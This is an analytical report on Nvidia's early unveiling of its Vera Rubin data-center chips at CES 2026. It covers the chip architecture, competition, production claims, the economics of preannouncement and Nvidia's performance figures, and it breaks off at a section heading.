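# Competition and the early unveiling of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at CES 2026

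## Nvidia's business and what happened at CES 2026

Nvidia is an American company that designs chips for artificial intelligence. On 5 January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a keynote at CES, the technology trade show held each January in Las Vegas. He presented Vera Rubin, the family of data-center chips that succeeds the Blackwell generation of late 2024. Nvidia usually saves such details for GTC, its spring developer conference. Huang's GTC keynote came ten weeks later, on 16 March, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026).

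The Verge's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin AI computing platform at CES 2026* (2026) called the announcement an "early launch", and several outlets framed it as a story about competition. "The pressure is on," wrote Nusca (2026) in *Nvidia rolls out its latest, greatest AI chip platform*, which put Nvidia's market share at an estimated 80%. Nusca listed its competitors as the chipmakers AMD and Intel, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which buy Nvidia's chips while designing their own.

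How far competition explains the early announcement is a separate question from what the announcement achieved. Nvidia might have announced the chips early because of its rivals and gained nothing by it. It might equally have followed its own production schedule and still persuaded some buyers to wait for Rubin.

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive the same day. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, and Kress went back to running only the finances.

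### What the chips do

A computer runs an AI model by combining a very long list of numbers, the model's parameters, with whatever the user types in. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of powerful cores (88 in Nvidia's new Vera CPU) that can each follow complicated and varied instructions. An AI accelerator is less versatile but has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, or graphics processing units, because it first made them for video games, where colouring millions of pixels takes the same sort of bulk arithmetic.

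Training builds the model by feeding it enormous quantities of text or images, measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting its parameters to make the error slightly smaller. This process repeats, often for weeks or months on thousands of accelerators that must stay synchronized. During inference, the finished model answers users and its parameters no longer change.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones. It generates its answer one token at a time, and each token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token, over trillions of tokens, but the developer does it once for each model, whereas the total arithmetic for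 inference grows with every user and question.

This is why companies price inference by the token. Suppose a machine costs $100 an hour to own and power and produces 100 million tokens an hour. Each million tokens then costs $1, and a machine that produces twice as many for the same $100 halves that cost. Huang's headline claim for Rubin was that it could cut the cost per token to as little as a tenth of Blackwell's.

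Nvidia still dominates the market for training AI models but faces far more competition in inference, which is serving finished models to the public, according to Reuters' *Nvidia says next-gen Rubin AI chips in full production* (2026), published on the day of the keynote. A laboratory that trains new models wants chips that can handle whatever its researchers try next, while a company that serves one finished model to millions of people can use a cheaper, more specialized chip suited to that model and save a little on every answer.

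### Who buys them

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud data-center operators, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, accounted for $60.1 billion, or about 56%, of the data-center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A handful of companies therefore buys most of the chips, but their share is shrinking. Sales to other customers, including smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, nearly tripled in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew by roughly 70%.

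The concentration arises because thousands of accelerators need a building, a cooling system and a grid connection to match, and the hyperscalers have these or the money to build them. They keep the machines busy by running their own AI products and renting out the remaining capacity by the hour to customers who could not fill a data center themselves, including many AI laboratories. Nvidia (2026) announced at CES, for example, that Microsoft's new Fairwater sites would grow to hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin "superchips", each of which joins one CPU to two GPUs. At 36 superchips to a cabinet, that means more than five thousand cabinets.

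A customer of that size brings a supplier large orders but may also design its own chips. Designing an advanced chip costs a great deal before the first one works, and few buyers need enough chips to save money by doing it. The hyperscalers do, and they are also the buyers whose orders matter most to Nvidia.

### From chips to whole racks

Nvidia used to sell chips and circuit boards, and other companies built the computers around them. That arrangement became inadequate as AI models grew. When a model is too large for one accelerator's memory, its operator has to divide it among several, which must then exchange intermediate results for every token, and the operator earns nothing from these expensive chips while they wait for data.

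Many recent models make the traffic between chips worse. In a "mixture of experts", part of the model is divided into many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips, so every chip sends bursts of tokens to every other. *NVIDIA CES 2026* (Bajarin, 2026), an analyst's account of the company's sessions at the show, gives the example of Kimi K2, which has 384 experts and uses eight for each token. For such a model, the links between chips can limit the speed of the whole system.

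Nvidia acquired much of the expertise it needed for those links when it completed its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, in 2020. Bajarin reports that Huang made a point at CES of crediting Nvidia's Israeli engineers with four of Rubin's six chips. Only the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPU are processors in the usual sense. The NVLink 6 switch connects the GPUs within a rack, the ConnectX-9 card and the Spectrum-6 switch connect machines across the data center, and the BlueField-4 handles storage and security so that the main processors don't have to.

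The main product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's third-generation rack-scale system, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that work as one computer. Each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with the others, for a total of about 260 terabytes a second across the rack. According to Nvidia's account of the keynote, Huang said the company sells computers in this form because engineers who design all the parts together can remove bottlenecks that they could not remove one chip at a time.

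Nvidia now earns money on the switches, network cards and CPUs as well as the GPUs, and Bajarin thinks the networking business alone could pass $70 billion by the end of the decade. A rival with a good accelerator also has more trouble selling it, because customers are comparing complete racks. Nvidia still offers a smaller option, a board of eight Rubin GPUs for servers with x86 processors, the kind that Intel and AMD make.

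### CUDA

Nvidia's software also helps it keep customers. Programmers use its GPUs through CUDA, which consists of extensions to ordinary programming languages, tools that translate the code into instructions for the chip, and a large stock of ready-made routines for common jobs. Nvidia makes CUDA only for its own chips, so a customer who switches to another accelerator has to adapt the code, find substitutes for the routines, retune everything for speed and check that the results are still correct.

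CUDA has had a long time to spread. In a talk that Andy730 published in Chinese as *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice-president who led CUDA's creation, said that it has more than 8,000 major applications and that more than 10 million developers build on Nvidia's GPUs. Leaving the platform is difficult, but Buck also gave buyers a reason to choose it. He said the same machines can train a model, serve it, or run a weather simulation, so a buyer who cannot predict next year's work takes less risk.

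Buck's figures come from Nvidia, and they measure how widely people use CUDA, not how hard it is to give up. Most AI researchers never write CUDA directly. They use frameworks such as PyTorch, which sit a level above it and can also run on AMD's GPUs and Google's TPU accelerators. A university group or mid-sized company with years of specialised code is probably stuck with CUDA in a way that Google is not. A hyperscaler that runs a few very large models can pay engineers to rewrite the parts that matter, and the savings per token may cover their salaries many times over. CUDA therefore seems to give Nvidia the least protection against losing its largest customers.

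### 5 January 2026

At a press briefing before the keynote, Dion Harris, a senior director in Nvidia's data-center business, described Vera Rubin as "six chips that make one AI supercomputer", The Verge reported.

Huang then spoke at the Fontainebleau, a hotel on the Las Vegas Strip. His presentation covered much besides Rubin, including a Mercedes-Benz with Nvidia's driving software and a pair of small robots. Huang said that the Rubin platform was in "full production", but Nvidia did not define the phrase. All six chips had come back from the manufacturers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026), and executives told Reuters that AI companies were already testing them in Nvidia's laboratories. Much of the speech was about inference, the part of the market where Nvidia's position is weaker. Huang described, for instance, a new layer of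 storage that helps a chatbot keep track of long conversations.

In its press release of the same day, Nvidia promised Rubin products from its partners in the second half of 2026, though the small print offered features only on a "when-and-if-available basis". The release listed 26 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as "expected to adopt" Rubin, which did not commit them to an order. A shorter, firmer list named eight cloud companies that would be among the first to deploy it during 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller specialists CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. By mid-November Nvidia reported racks shipping at five of these eight. Secwatch.observer's short summary of the results did not include Amazon, Lambda or Nscale among the five, but this is weak evidence that they had received nothing.

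Nvidia's press release included praise from twelve chief executives. Most of them wrote about what Rubin would do for their own companies. Sundar Pichai of Google, which has its own TPUs as an alternative, wrote instead of the "substantial customer demand we see for NVIDIA GPUs". Google has to stock Nvidia's chips because its cloud customers ask for them, whatever chips it prefers for its own models.

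After the speech, financial analysts asked Huang about Groq, a start-up whose chip technology and staff Nvidia had acquired the month before. The staff included executives who had helped Google design its chips. Huang said the deal "won't affect our core business" but might lead to new products.

Intel also presented that day, mainly with laptop chips, and AMD came last. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, began at 6:30 p.m. at the Venetian. ServeTheHome's *AMD CES 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* lists her talk as the show's official opening keynote, although Nvidia said Huang opened CES. Su gave what AMD (2026) called an "early look" at Helios, its own rack-scale system. That day, Nvidia and AMD each showed buyers a cabinet of chips that was not yet on sale.

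Nvidia must have known that AMD was coming, because the organisers had published Su's slot in advance in AAP's *Dr. Lisa Su, Chair and CEO of AMD, to Keynote CES 2026*. Huang would very likely have been in Las Vegas whatever AMD did, since he had also given a CES keynote in January 2025. But he held up graphics cards for gamers that year, so his decision to bring data-center chips in 2026 still needs explaining.

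## How early the announcement was and why it came then

Nvidia gave the details of Rubin ten weeks before the conference where it normally would have. The name had been public since 2024, and the delivery date did not change. Some reports from the week of CES confused the announcement with the delivery and said that the chips themselves were coming early.

### When Nvidia named, described and promised Rubin

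Huang first named Rubin on 2 June 2024, just before Computex, a computer trade show in Taiwan. King and Savov (2024) reported for Bloomberg that he planned to upgrade Nvidia's accelerators every year, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and the Rubin platform in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Rubin revealed as Blackwell successor, powerful Vera CPU coming too* (2024), Nvidia also announced the Vera CPU, a board that joins it to the Rubin GPU, a new generation of fast memory called HBM4, and a later Rubin Ultra. Nvidia showed Vera Rubin again at GTC 2025, so Klotz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*, treated its production status as the main news of the CES keynote.

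The news agency AFP gave a different date, writing in a report carried by Malay Mail (2026) that Nvidia had "first announced" Vera Rubin in September. AFP was probably referring to a press release of 9 September 2025, in which Nvidia (2025) introduced the Rubin CPX, an additional GPU for very long inputs, such as a million tokens of computer code. Nvidia planned to sell the CPX inside a version of the Vera Rubin rack. Rubin itself had already been public for fifteen months.

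In January Nvidia published the Rubin GPU's speed and memory, the make-up of the rack and a list of early customers, much of which it would ordinarily have kept for the spring. At GTC it still had a seventh chip to announce, the Groq 3 LPU, which came out of the Groq deal that analysts had asked Huang about at CES. In the same press release, dated 16 March, Nvidia (2026) also named two more cloud companies that would offer Rubin, Crusoe and Together AI.

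Nvidia promised Rubin products for the second half of 2026 in both months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) noted that volume production in the second half was consistent with Nvidia's projections from before January. Buyers therefore learned what Rubin would be like ten weeks earlier, but the promised delivery date did not change.

### What "full production" meant

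Zuhair (2026), in *NVIDIA's 'Revolutionary' Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule* on the technology site Wccftech, took Huang's phrase to mean that Rubin was running almost two quarters early. Zuhair noted that Kress, the finance chief, had previously placed mass production in the second half of 2026. Hoffman (2026), in *Nvidia speeds up chip release as AI competition intensifies*, also wrote of Nvidia "pulling forward production schedules". Hoffman's evidence was that Nvidia usually unveils new chips in the spring, but an early unveiling does not show that production started early.

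Zuhair's inference is weaker than it looks because it compares a date for making chips with a date for making computers. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to another company's design, first returns a small batch for engineers to test, and they may order corrections. Customers then try samples with their own software while the foundry raises its output. Each wafer, the silicon disc from which the foundry cuts many chips, takes roughly three months or more to pass through an advanced factory. Other companies then attach the memory, mount the chips on boards, and assemble and test the racks. A foundry could therefore be making Rubin chips in quantity in January for racks that reach buyers in August, and the project would be on time. Zuhair's article quotes Nvidia's promise of products in the second half of the year and expects customers to receive them then.

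Tom's Hardware gave a more modest account in January, reporting that Nvidia was pleased with how the first chips ran and expected to ramp up production of complete racks in the second half of the year. WIRED also reported that the schedule was unchanged, and wrote that it was unclear what Nvidia meant by "full production", since makers of advanced chips usually start with small volumes during testing.

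Later reports make "full production" look generous even as a description of the chips alone. Nvidia shipped its first Vera Rubin samples to customers only in late February, about seven weeks after the keynote, according to MarketBeat's account of that month's call with investors. Until then, AI companies had been testing the chips in Nvidia's own laboratories. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, published in August, dated the ramp-up of the CPUs, GPUs and other components to the spring. At CES, Huang had described six chips, including the Vera CPU, as being in full production. Wccftech, which had reported full production in January, put the start of Vera's full production in the second half of May.

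Nvidia meanwhile made three announcements about full production. In January it wrote that Rubin "is in full production", and in March that seven chips were "now in full production". In a release from Taipei on 31 May, Nvidia (2026) wrote that the platform was "ramping into full production", which taken literally is an earlier stage than the one it had claimed in January. GamesBeat added "again" to the headline of *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026), which also mentioned the two earlier announcements.

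The statements are easier to reconcile if Nvidia meant something different each time. By May it was talking largely about finished systems, and it listed server makers such as Dell, Foxconn and Supermicro as already building them, in a supply chain of more than 350 factories in 30 countries. But Nvidia never explained the change, and its January statement was about the Rubin platform as a whole. In January, a buyer could safely have concluded only that the designs worked and that some manufacturing had begun. That was useful to know, because a serious design fault found at this stage can delay a product by months, but it was not evidence that delivery would come two quarters early.

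### From doubts in June to $20 billion of sales

In the Taipei release, Nvidia said production shipments would start "this fall", which is in the second half of the year but not at its start. Rubin was already rumoured to be late, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* (2026) said the release "crushes" those rumours. Later that month, Lee's *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reported that Nvidia's server suppliers expected to finish the changeover between products in the second quarter and to see business pick up from the third. Suppliers have reason to sound confident about their largest customer, but they also see its orders before anyone else does, and their forecast was correct in this case.

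Nvidia shipped the first racks for revenue in August, Tom's Hardware reported that month. This was about seven months after CES and slightly ahead of the autumn start Nvidia had given in May. Kress told investors that every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and system maker had placed orders. She expected Rubin to bring in about 20% of data-center revenue in the quarter from late July to 25 October. Tom's Hardware estimated that share at just under $20 billion, based on Nvidia's forecast of about $108 billion in total revenue and data centers' recent 92% share of sales.

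Nvidia confirmed on 17 November that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped". Rubin's sales in its first quarter were $20 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), almost exactly the amount forecast. Its share of data-center revenue was a little lower than forecast, at about 19%, because Nvidia's other data-center products sold better than the company had expected.

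The number of machines this represents is harder to estimate. Nvidia called the ramp the fastest in its history, but Blackwood (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that the company published neither the number of racks nor their average price. A record in dollars is also easier to set when the whole business has doubled in a year. Still, $20 billion is far too much for a token delivery, so Nvidia did meet the date it had given before, during and after CES.

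### Why January?

Huang attributed the timing to demand, saying in Nvidia's January release that Rubin had come "at exactly the right moment", with the need for computing "going through the roof". High demand is a good reason to build chips quickly, but a weaker reason to describe them half a year before anyone can buy them, since a company that can already sell what it makes does not obviously need more interest.

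Demand explains the timing better if buyers needed the notice to prepare. The new rack has no fans and relies entirely on liquid cooling, according to Klotz, so owners cannot simply install it in an older building. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026) said that "everyone will need the extra time to get ready". But the companies with the most to prepare must have known already, since Microsoft could hardly have planned sites for hundreds of thousands of Rubin superchips in response to a speech given the same day.

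Other explanations point to competition. A Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives said Nvidia shared the early details as "part of a push to keep the industry hooked on its hardware". Hoffman, writing in Semafor, saw them as a sign of escalating competition, at a time when Google was finding outside customers for its TPUs. GamesBeat called the unveiling a marketing strategy "surely meant to scare competitors". Bloomberg's explanation suggests Nvidia was addressing customers who might leave, while GamesBeat's suggests the audience was competitors who might give up or change their plans.

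Austin Lyons, a chip analyst whom WIRED interviewed, read the announcement as Nvidia's way of telling investors that Rubin was on track, after rumours on Wall Street that it was behind schedule.

Huang may also have unveiled the chips at CES because he had a keynote to fill and, unlike in 2025, no new gaming cards to show. That would explain why data-center chips took up so much of the speech, but not why Nvidia published a full set of specifications with it.

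Competition is the explanation that needs the most care, because reporters often use it to explain Nvidia's announcements. When Huang first named Rubin in 2024, TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils next-generation Rubin AI chips* (2024) also said that the news had come sooner than expected and attributed the timing to fierce competition in AI chips. Nvidia had rivals in June 2024, March 2025 and January 2026, so their existence alone cannot explain why it broke with its usual calendar on only one of those dates. A better argument would identify something that changed in late 2025, which Hoffman at least tries to do by mentioning Google's new customers.

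The explanations lead to different expectations. If Nvidia had been speeding up to meet demand or outrun its rivals, Rubin should have arrived ahead of the old schedule, but it did not. If Nvidia wanted to keep wavering customers, it should have given them figures for comparing Rubin with an alternative, especially its running cost. It did give such figures, but they compared Rubin with Nvidia's own Blackwell, not with anything from AMD or Google. If Nvidia was answering rumours of delay, it should have made the production status prominent and returned to it whenever the rumours resurfaced. This is close to what happened. "Full production" was the newest part of the CES announcement, and Nvidia repeated the phrase in Taipei when people were again saying that Rubin was late.

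Lyons therefore seems to have the best account of what Nvidia chose to emphasize, though the other accounts could also be true. A rumour that Rubin is late does far more damage if customers can buy from a competitor, so a company under competitive pressure has more reason to deny it. The strongest evidence would be Nvidia planning documents that show when it decided to move the details to January and whether the rumours came first. Without those, if Nvidia again gives the details of its next data-center chips at CES in January 2027, with no rumours to answer, the 2026 change will look more like a new habit than a response to rumours.

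### The economics of preannouncement

Economists call it preannouncement when a company announces a product well before it can deliver it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's 1986 paper *Installed Base and Compatibility* analysed the practice in markets where a product becomes more useful as more people own it. Telephones are the simplest example, and a chip with a lot of software written for it is another.

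In Farrell and Saloner's model, users arrive one after another and each chooses a technology for good. A new technology, incompatible with the old one, will appear at a later date. If nobody knows it is coming, everyone who arrives before then picks the old technology, whose user base keeps growing and becomes harder to leave. If its maker announces it in advance, some of these users wait. The old technology then has fewer users when the new one appears, and the new one already has people ready to adopt it. The announcement alone can decide which technology wins. Farrell and Saloner also showed that this can leave society worse off, because the people who wait ignore the effect on those who have already bought the old technology and will be left in a shrinking group.

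Nvidia's position in 2026 was nearly the reverse of the one in the model. It already had the large user base, and Rubin runs the CUDA software that its customers use on older chips. The model's logic still applies, but to the user bases of Nvidia's rivals. Each buyer of a rival's accelerator adapts programs for it, reports faults and trains staff, which makes that accelerator a little easier for the next buyer to choose. An order that Nvidia keeps by announcing early is therefore worth somewhat more to it than the revenue, particularly while the rival has few customers. The effect is weaker for a hyperscaler's in-house chip, because the hyperscaler can fund the software whether or not anyone else uses the chip.

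*Truth or Consequences*, a 2001 paper by Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao, examines "vaporware", products that companies announce and then deliver late or never. Delays are often honest mistakes, but the paper shows how a company might deliberately announce an unrealistic date to persuade a competitor that developing a similar product is no longer worth the money. Its data on software announcements suggest that some companies did this. The same theory is behind GamesBeat's remark about scaring competitors.

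The theory that companies announce products early to deter rivals from entering a market, then deliver late or never, fits Rubin poorly. AMD had its own rack to show the same evening and Google was already selling access to its TPUs, so neither was still deciding whether to enter. Rubin also arrived when Nvidia had said it would. The Rubin CPX comes closer to the pattern. Nvidia announced it in September 2025, and Tom's Hardware reported that by GTC 2026 Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck was discussing the decision to shelve it. Nothing suggests that Nvidia announced CPX in bad faith, but the episode shows why a sensible buyer discounts a chip that has only been announced, and why Nvidia wanted people to know that the main Rubin chips had come back from the foundry and worked.

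The main danger of announcing a product early is that customers may stop buying the company's current one. The standard example is Osborne Computer, an American maker of portable computers that talked about its next model in 1983 before it could ship it. Dealers cut their orders, and the company went bankrupt that September, although later accounts disagree about how much the announcement contributed.

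Nvidia seems to have taken the risk seriously. According to Bloomberg's report, it coupled the news about Rubin with assurances that its earlier generations were still performing well. Its sales show no sign of an Osborne problem. Data-center revenue was about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and about $89 billion (calculated from the growth rate Blackwood gives) in the quarter to July 2026, before Nvidia had sold any Rubin racks. In the following quarter, when Rubin was on sale, the rest of the data-center business still brought in almost $88 billion.

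These figures do not rule out postponed orders. When a product is scarce, the next customer in the queue replaces anyone who drops out, so the seller's revenue stays the same. Lee's suppliers were still racing to keep up with orders in June. This scarcity also let Nvidia announce early at much less risk than a company with unsold stock would have faced.

### When it pays to wait

Whether a buyer should wait for Rubin depends on how much better it is and how long it takes to arrive. Suppose a company has one space to fill in its data center. It can buy a rival's system today and earn $10 million a month after running costs, or $360 million over 36 months. Or it can leave the space empty until it can buy a Rubin system at the same price, which would earn $14 million a month but only until the same end date, perhaps because the company's contract with its own customer expires then. These numbers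 are invented and are not based on how the real machines compare.

If Rubin arrives after *d* months, it earns 14 × (36 − *d*) million dollars. Waiting is worthwhile if this exceeds 360 million dollars, so the delay must be less than about 10.3 months.

| Delay | Months in use | Rubin earns | Compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30 | $420 million | $60 million more |
| 8 months | 28 | $392 million | $32 million more |
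| 10 months | 26 | $364 million | $4 million more |
| 12 months | 24 | $336 million | $24 million less |

For a buyer deciding on 5 January 2026, the break-even delivery date was in mid-November. Nvidia's promise of "the second half of 2026" covered dates on both sides of it, so the right choice depended on the buyer's place in the queue. A customer near the front, with delivery in August, should have waited, while one who could expect a rack only at Christmas should have bought the rival's system.

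The result also depends on the size of Rubin's advantage. If Rubin earned only $11 million a month, waiting would be worthwhile only for delays of up to just over three months, so a buyer in January should not wait for a product due in the second half of the year. To justify a six-month wait, Rubin would have to earn at least $12 million a month, 20% more than the rival. Nvidia therefore has a reason to publish impressive performance figures as early as it can, and buyers have a reason to check them.

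Rumours of delay also affect this calculation. Suppose a buyer expects Rubin in eight months and stands to gain $32 million by waiting. If the buyer comes to see a one-in-three chance of a further six-month slip, the average wait rises to ten months and the expected gain falls to $4 million. At even odds, the average wait is eleven months and the buyer can expect to lose $10 million by waiting. Nvidia can save the order by convincing the buyer that production is on track, without improving Rubin or delivering it sooner, so an announcement meant for nervous investors could also have persuaded customers to wait.

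The example leaves out several things. Money earned now is worth more than money earned in two years, and prices for AI services may fall before Rubin arrives. Both favour buying at once. But if the space has no fixed end date, a buyer who waits can keep the better machine running for longer and recover some of the lost time. A buyer with plenty of power and floor space can install the rival's system now and Rubin later. The same calculation also applies with Blackwell in place of the rival's system, in which case the customer is postponing an order from Nvidia itself.

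### How many orders could ten weeks move?

Nvidia would have published the details on 16 March anyway. The early announcement could only change the minds of buyers who were going to sign for another system between 5 January and 16 March and could not easily cancel afterwards. Buyers deciding later would have had the same information and a shorter wait for Rubin.

That buyer also had to learn something new from the keynote. The largest customers, which have the most realistic alternatives to Nvidia, cannot have learned much. Several of their chief executives had already supplied endorsements for the press release, and Zuhair noted that OpenAI had publicly committed to Rubin before CES. Smaller cloud providers and ordinary businesses were more likely to be hearing the details for the first time.

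By a rough estimate, the early announcement affected less than 0.2% of a year's orders. Ten weeks is 19% of a year. Customers other than the hyperscalers accounted for about 44% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and if their share was the same in January, their orders over ten weeks came to about 8% of a year's sales. The estimate assumes that a fifth of these buyers, by value, were seriously considering a rival's system, and that one in ten of those was close enough to the break-even point for the new details to change the decision. The last two fractions are guesses, but doubling both still leaves the total under 1%.

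Even a small percentage of Nvidia's sales is a lot of money, however. On data-center sales of $300 billion a year, a round figure between its pace before CES and its pace by the summer, the two estimates come to roughly $500 million and $2 billion. Customers who put off buying Blackwell would have offset some of this. But Nvidia gave up very little by moving part of a presentation from March to January, apart from letting its rivals see the specifications ten weeks sooner. So competition may well have been a reason for the early date, even though announcing early can have won Nvidia only a few orders.

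## How Nvidia arrives at its cost claims for Rubin

In January, the only comparisons between Rubin and Blackwell available to buyers were four from Nvidia. A Rubin GPU would run finished models five times as fast and train new ones 3.5 times as fast. Each token would cost as little as a tenth as much, and training a mixture-of-experts model would take a quarter as many GPUs. The speeds come from the chip's specifications, while the savings are forecasts for particular models and conditions. Tests on real machines have since shown Rubin's advantage ranging from under 2 times to 30 times. Much of that range depends on how quickly each user must get an answer.

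### Inside the rack

An NVL72 rack weighs about 4,000 pounds and holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, according to Nvidia's description from March. Each compute tray has four Rubin GPUs, two Vera CPUs, eight ConnectX-9 cards and one BlueField-4 processor. The CPUs run the ordinary software around the model and distribute the work. The switch trays hold the NVLink 6 switches, which connect to the GPUs through about 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack. The sixth chip, the Spectrum-6 switch, is in separate networking racks.

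The Rubin GPU consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, each about as large as a chip factory can print. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026) reports that they have 336 billion transistors in total, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell. The package also contains 288 gigabytes of HBM4 memory, which holds the model while it runs. Each Vera CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of slower memory, three times as much as its predecessor, where the GPUs can store data they don't immediately need.

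### Five times the speed from 1.6 times the transistors

Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops for inference and 35 for training, where a petaflop is a million billion operations a second. Tom's Hardware noted in January that the baseline is the 10-petaflop GPU in GB200, the original Blackwell system, rather than the faster GB300, or Blackwell Ultra, which followed in 2025. Rubin is therefore rated at five times the baseline for inference and 3.5 times for training, and it is a mistake to report the fivefold gain for training. Nvidia put the cost per token at a tenth of Blackwell's in its January release, again in March and on its current product page, so reports of a seventh have no basis in its documents.

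Nvidia's current specifications list Rubin's 50 petaflops as a "sparse" figure and its 35 as "dense". In sparse arithmetic the chip skips two of every four numbers, so it finishes the same nominal work sooner. Blackwell's 10 petaflops is a dense figure, and its sparse rating is 20. Like for like, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in dense arithmetic and 2.5 times as fast in sparse.

Nvidia has a reason for mixing the two. To use sparsity on older chips, developers had to remove half of a model's parameters in a fixed pattern, and few did. Rubin can instead compress intermediate results as the model runs. Nvidia's July account of the design gives the example of attention, the step in which a model works out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The chip calculates all the scores, keeps two of every four, and does the remaining steps on those alone. A real model's arithmetic should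 therefore speed up by a factor of 3.5 to 5, depending on how much of its work tolerates this compression.

Five times the speed with 1.6 times the transistors works out to about 3.1 times the speed per transistor. Reuters reported that Huang credited this gain to a proprietary data format, which he hoped the rest of the industry would adopt. The format, NVFP4, stores each number in four bits instead of the 16 that developers traditionally used.

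NVFP4 stores each number in four bits, which can distinguish only 16 values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover the range a model needs, it groups numbers into blocks of 16 that share a multiplier. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the multiplier is 0.02, because 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. A parameter of 0.055 in the same block is 2.75 times the multiplier, so the chip stores it as 3 and reads it back as 0.06. The multiplier takes eight bits per block, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number. The model then needs less than a third of the memory it would at 16 bits, and the circuits that multiply such short numbers are much smaller.

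The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. Koparkar (2026) wrote in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that the format works "without sacrificing output quality". MLPerf, the main industry benchmark, has a slightly looser standard, requiring most language models to score at least 99% of what their uncompressed versions achieve.

Blackwell also uses NVFP4, but Rubin is faster because Nvidia devoted more of the new chip to the format. Rubin's matrix units process twice as much data per clock tick as Blackwell's, and Rubin has more of them. The improvement is far smaller in 16-bit arithmetic, where Rubin manages 4 petaflops and Blackwell 2.5. That is a gain of 1.6 times, exactly the growth in transistors. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026), an engineer's notes that separate Nvidia's specifications from its marketing, puts the gain in computing over GB300 at 1.6 to 5 times.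 A research group whose programs need 16-bit precision should expect a gain near the bottom of that range.

### The memory limit

The speed of reading from memory often limits a chip more than the speed of its arithmetic. To generate one token, a GPU has to read every parameter the model uses for that token, and its arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives.

Mixture-of-experts models reduce this reading as well as the arithmetic. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. At 4.5 bits per parameter, that is 18 gigabytes. Suppose a model reads 20 gigabytes per token. Nvidia announced a memory speed of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, so one GPU could generate at most 22,000 ÷ 20 = 1,100 tokens a second for a single user. Blackwell, at 8 terabytes a second, could generate at most 400. More petaflops would not raise either number. An operator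 can exceed these limits by spreading the model over many GPUs that read their shares at the same time, but this increases traffic over NVLink.

Nvidia has since lowered Rubin's memory speed from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second and its NVLink speed from 3.6 to 3, while leaving the computing figures unchanged, according to *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, from the Hungarian site PCWPlus. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October that the company had quietly edited the specifications. The lower memory speed reduces the limit in the example from 1,100 tokens a second to 960. Rubin's memory is now 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell's, down from 2.75.

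The memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second was a late increase. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) gave the original target as 13 and attributed the rise to competition with AMD's upcoming MI455X. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reported a similar increase in the GPU's power rating, from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. If both reports are right, competition affected the chip's specifications, and Nvidia could not deliver all of the extra memory bandwidth.

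A model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in a conversation so that it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation before every new word. This key-value cache takes up more memory as the conversation gets longer. In the recorded sessions that MLPerf uses to test AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps), the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

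When the cache no longer fits, the operator can discard it and recompute it later, or store it elsewhere. The storage layer Huang described at CES, later named CMX, is meant for the second option. As ServeTheHome explained, Nvidia supplies the networking parts and software, and its partners build the machines around solid-state drives. Nvidia promises up to five times as many tokens per second as with traditional storage. That figure applies to work that would otherwise wait for ordinary storage, so a buyer cannot multiply it by the tenfold saving.

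### How 2.4 times the memory speed can serve eight times the users

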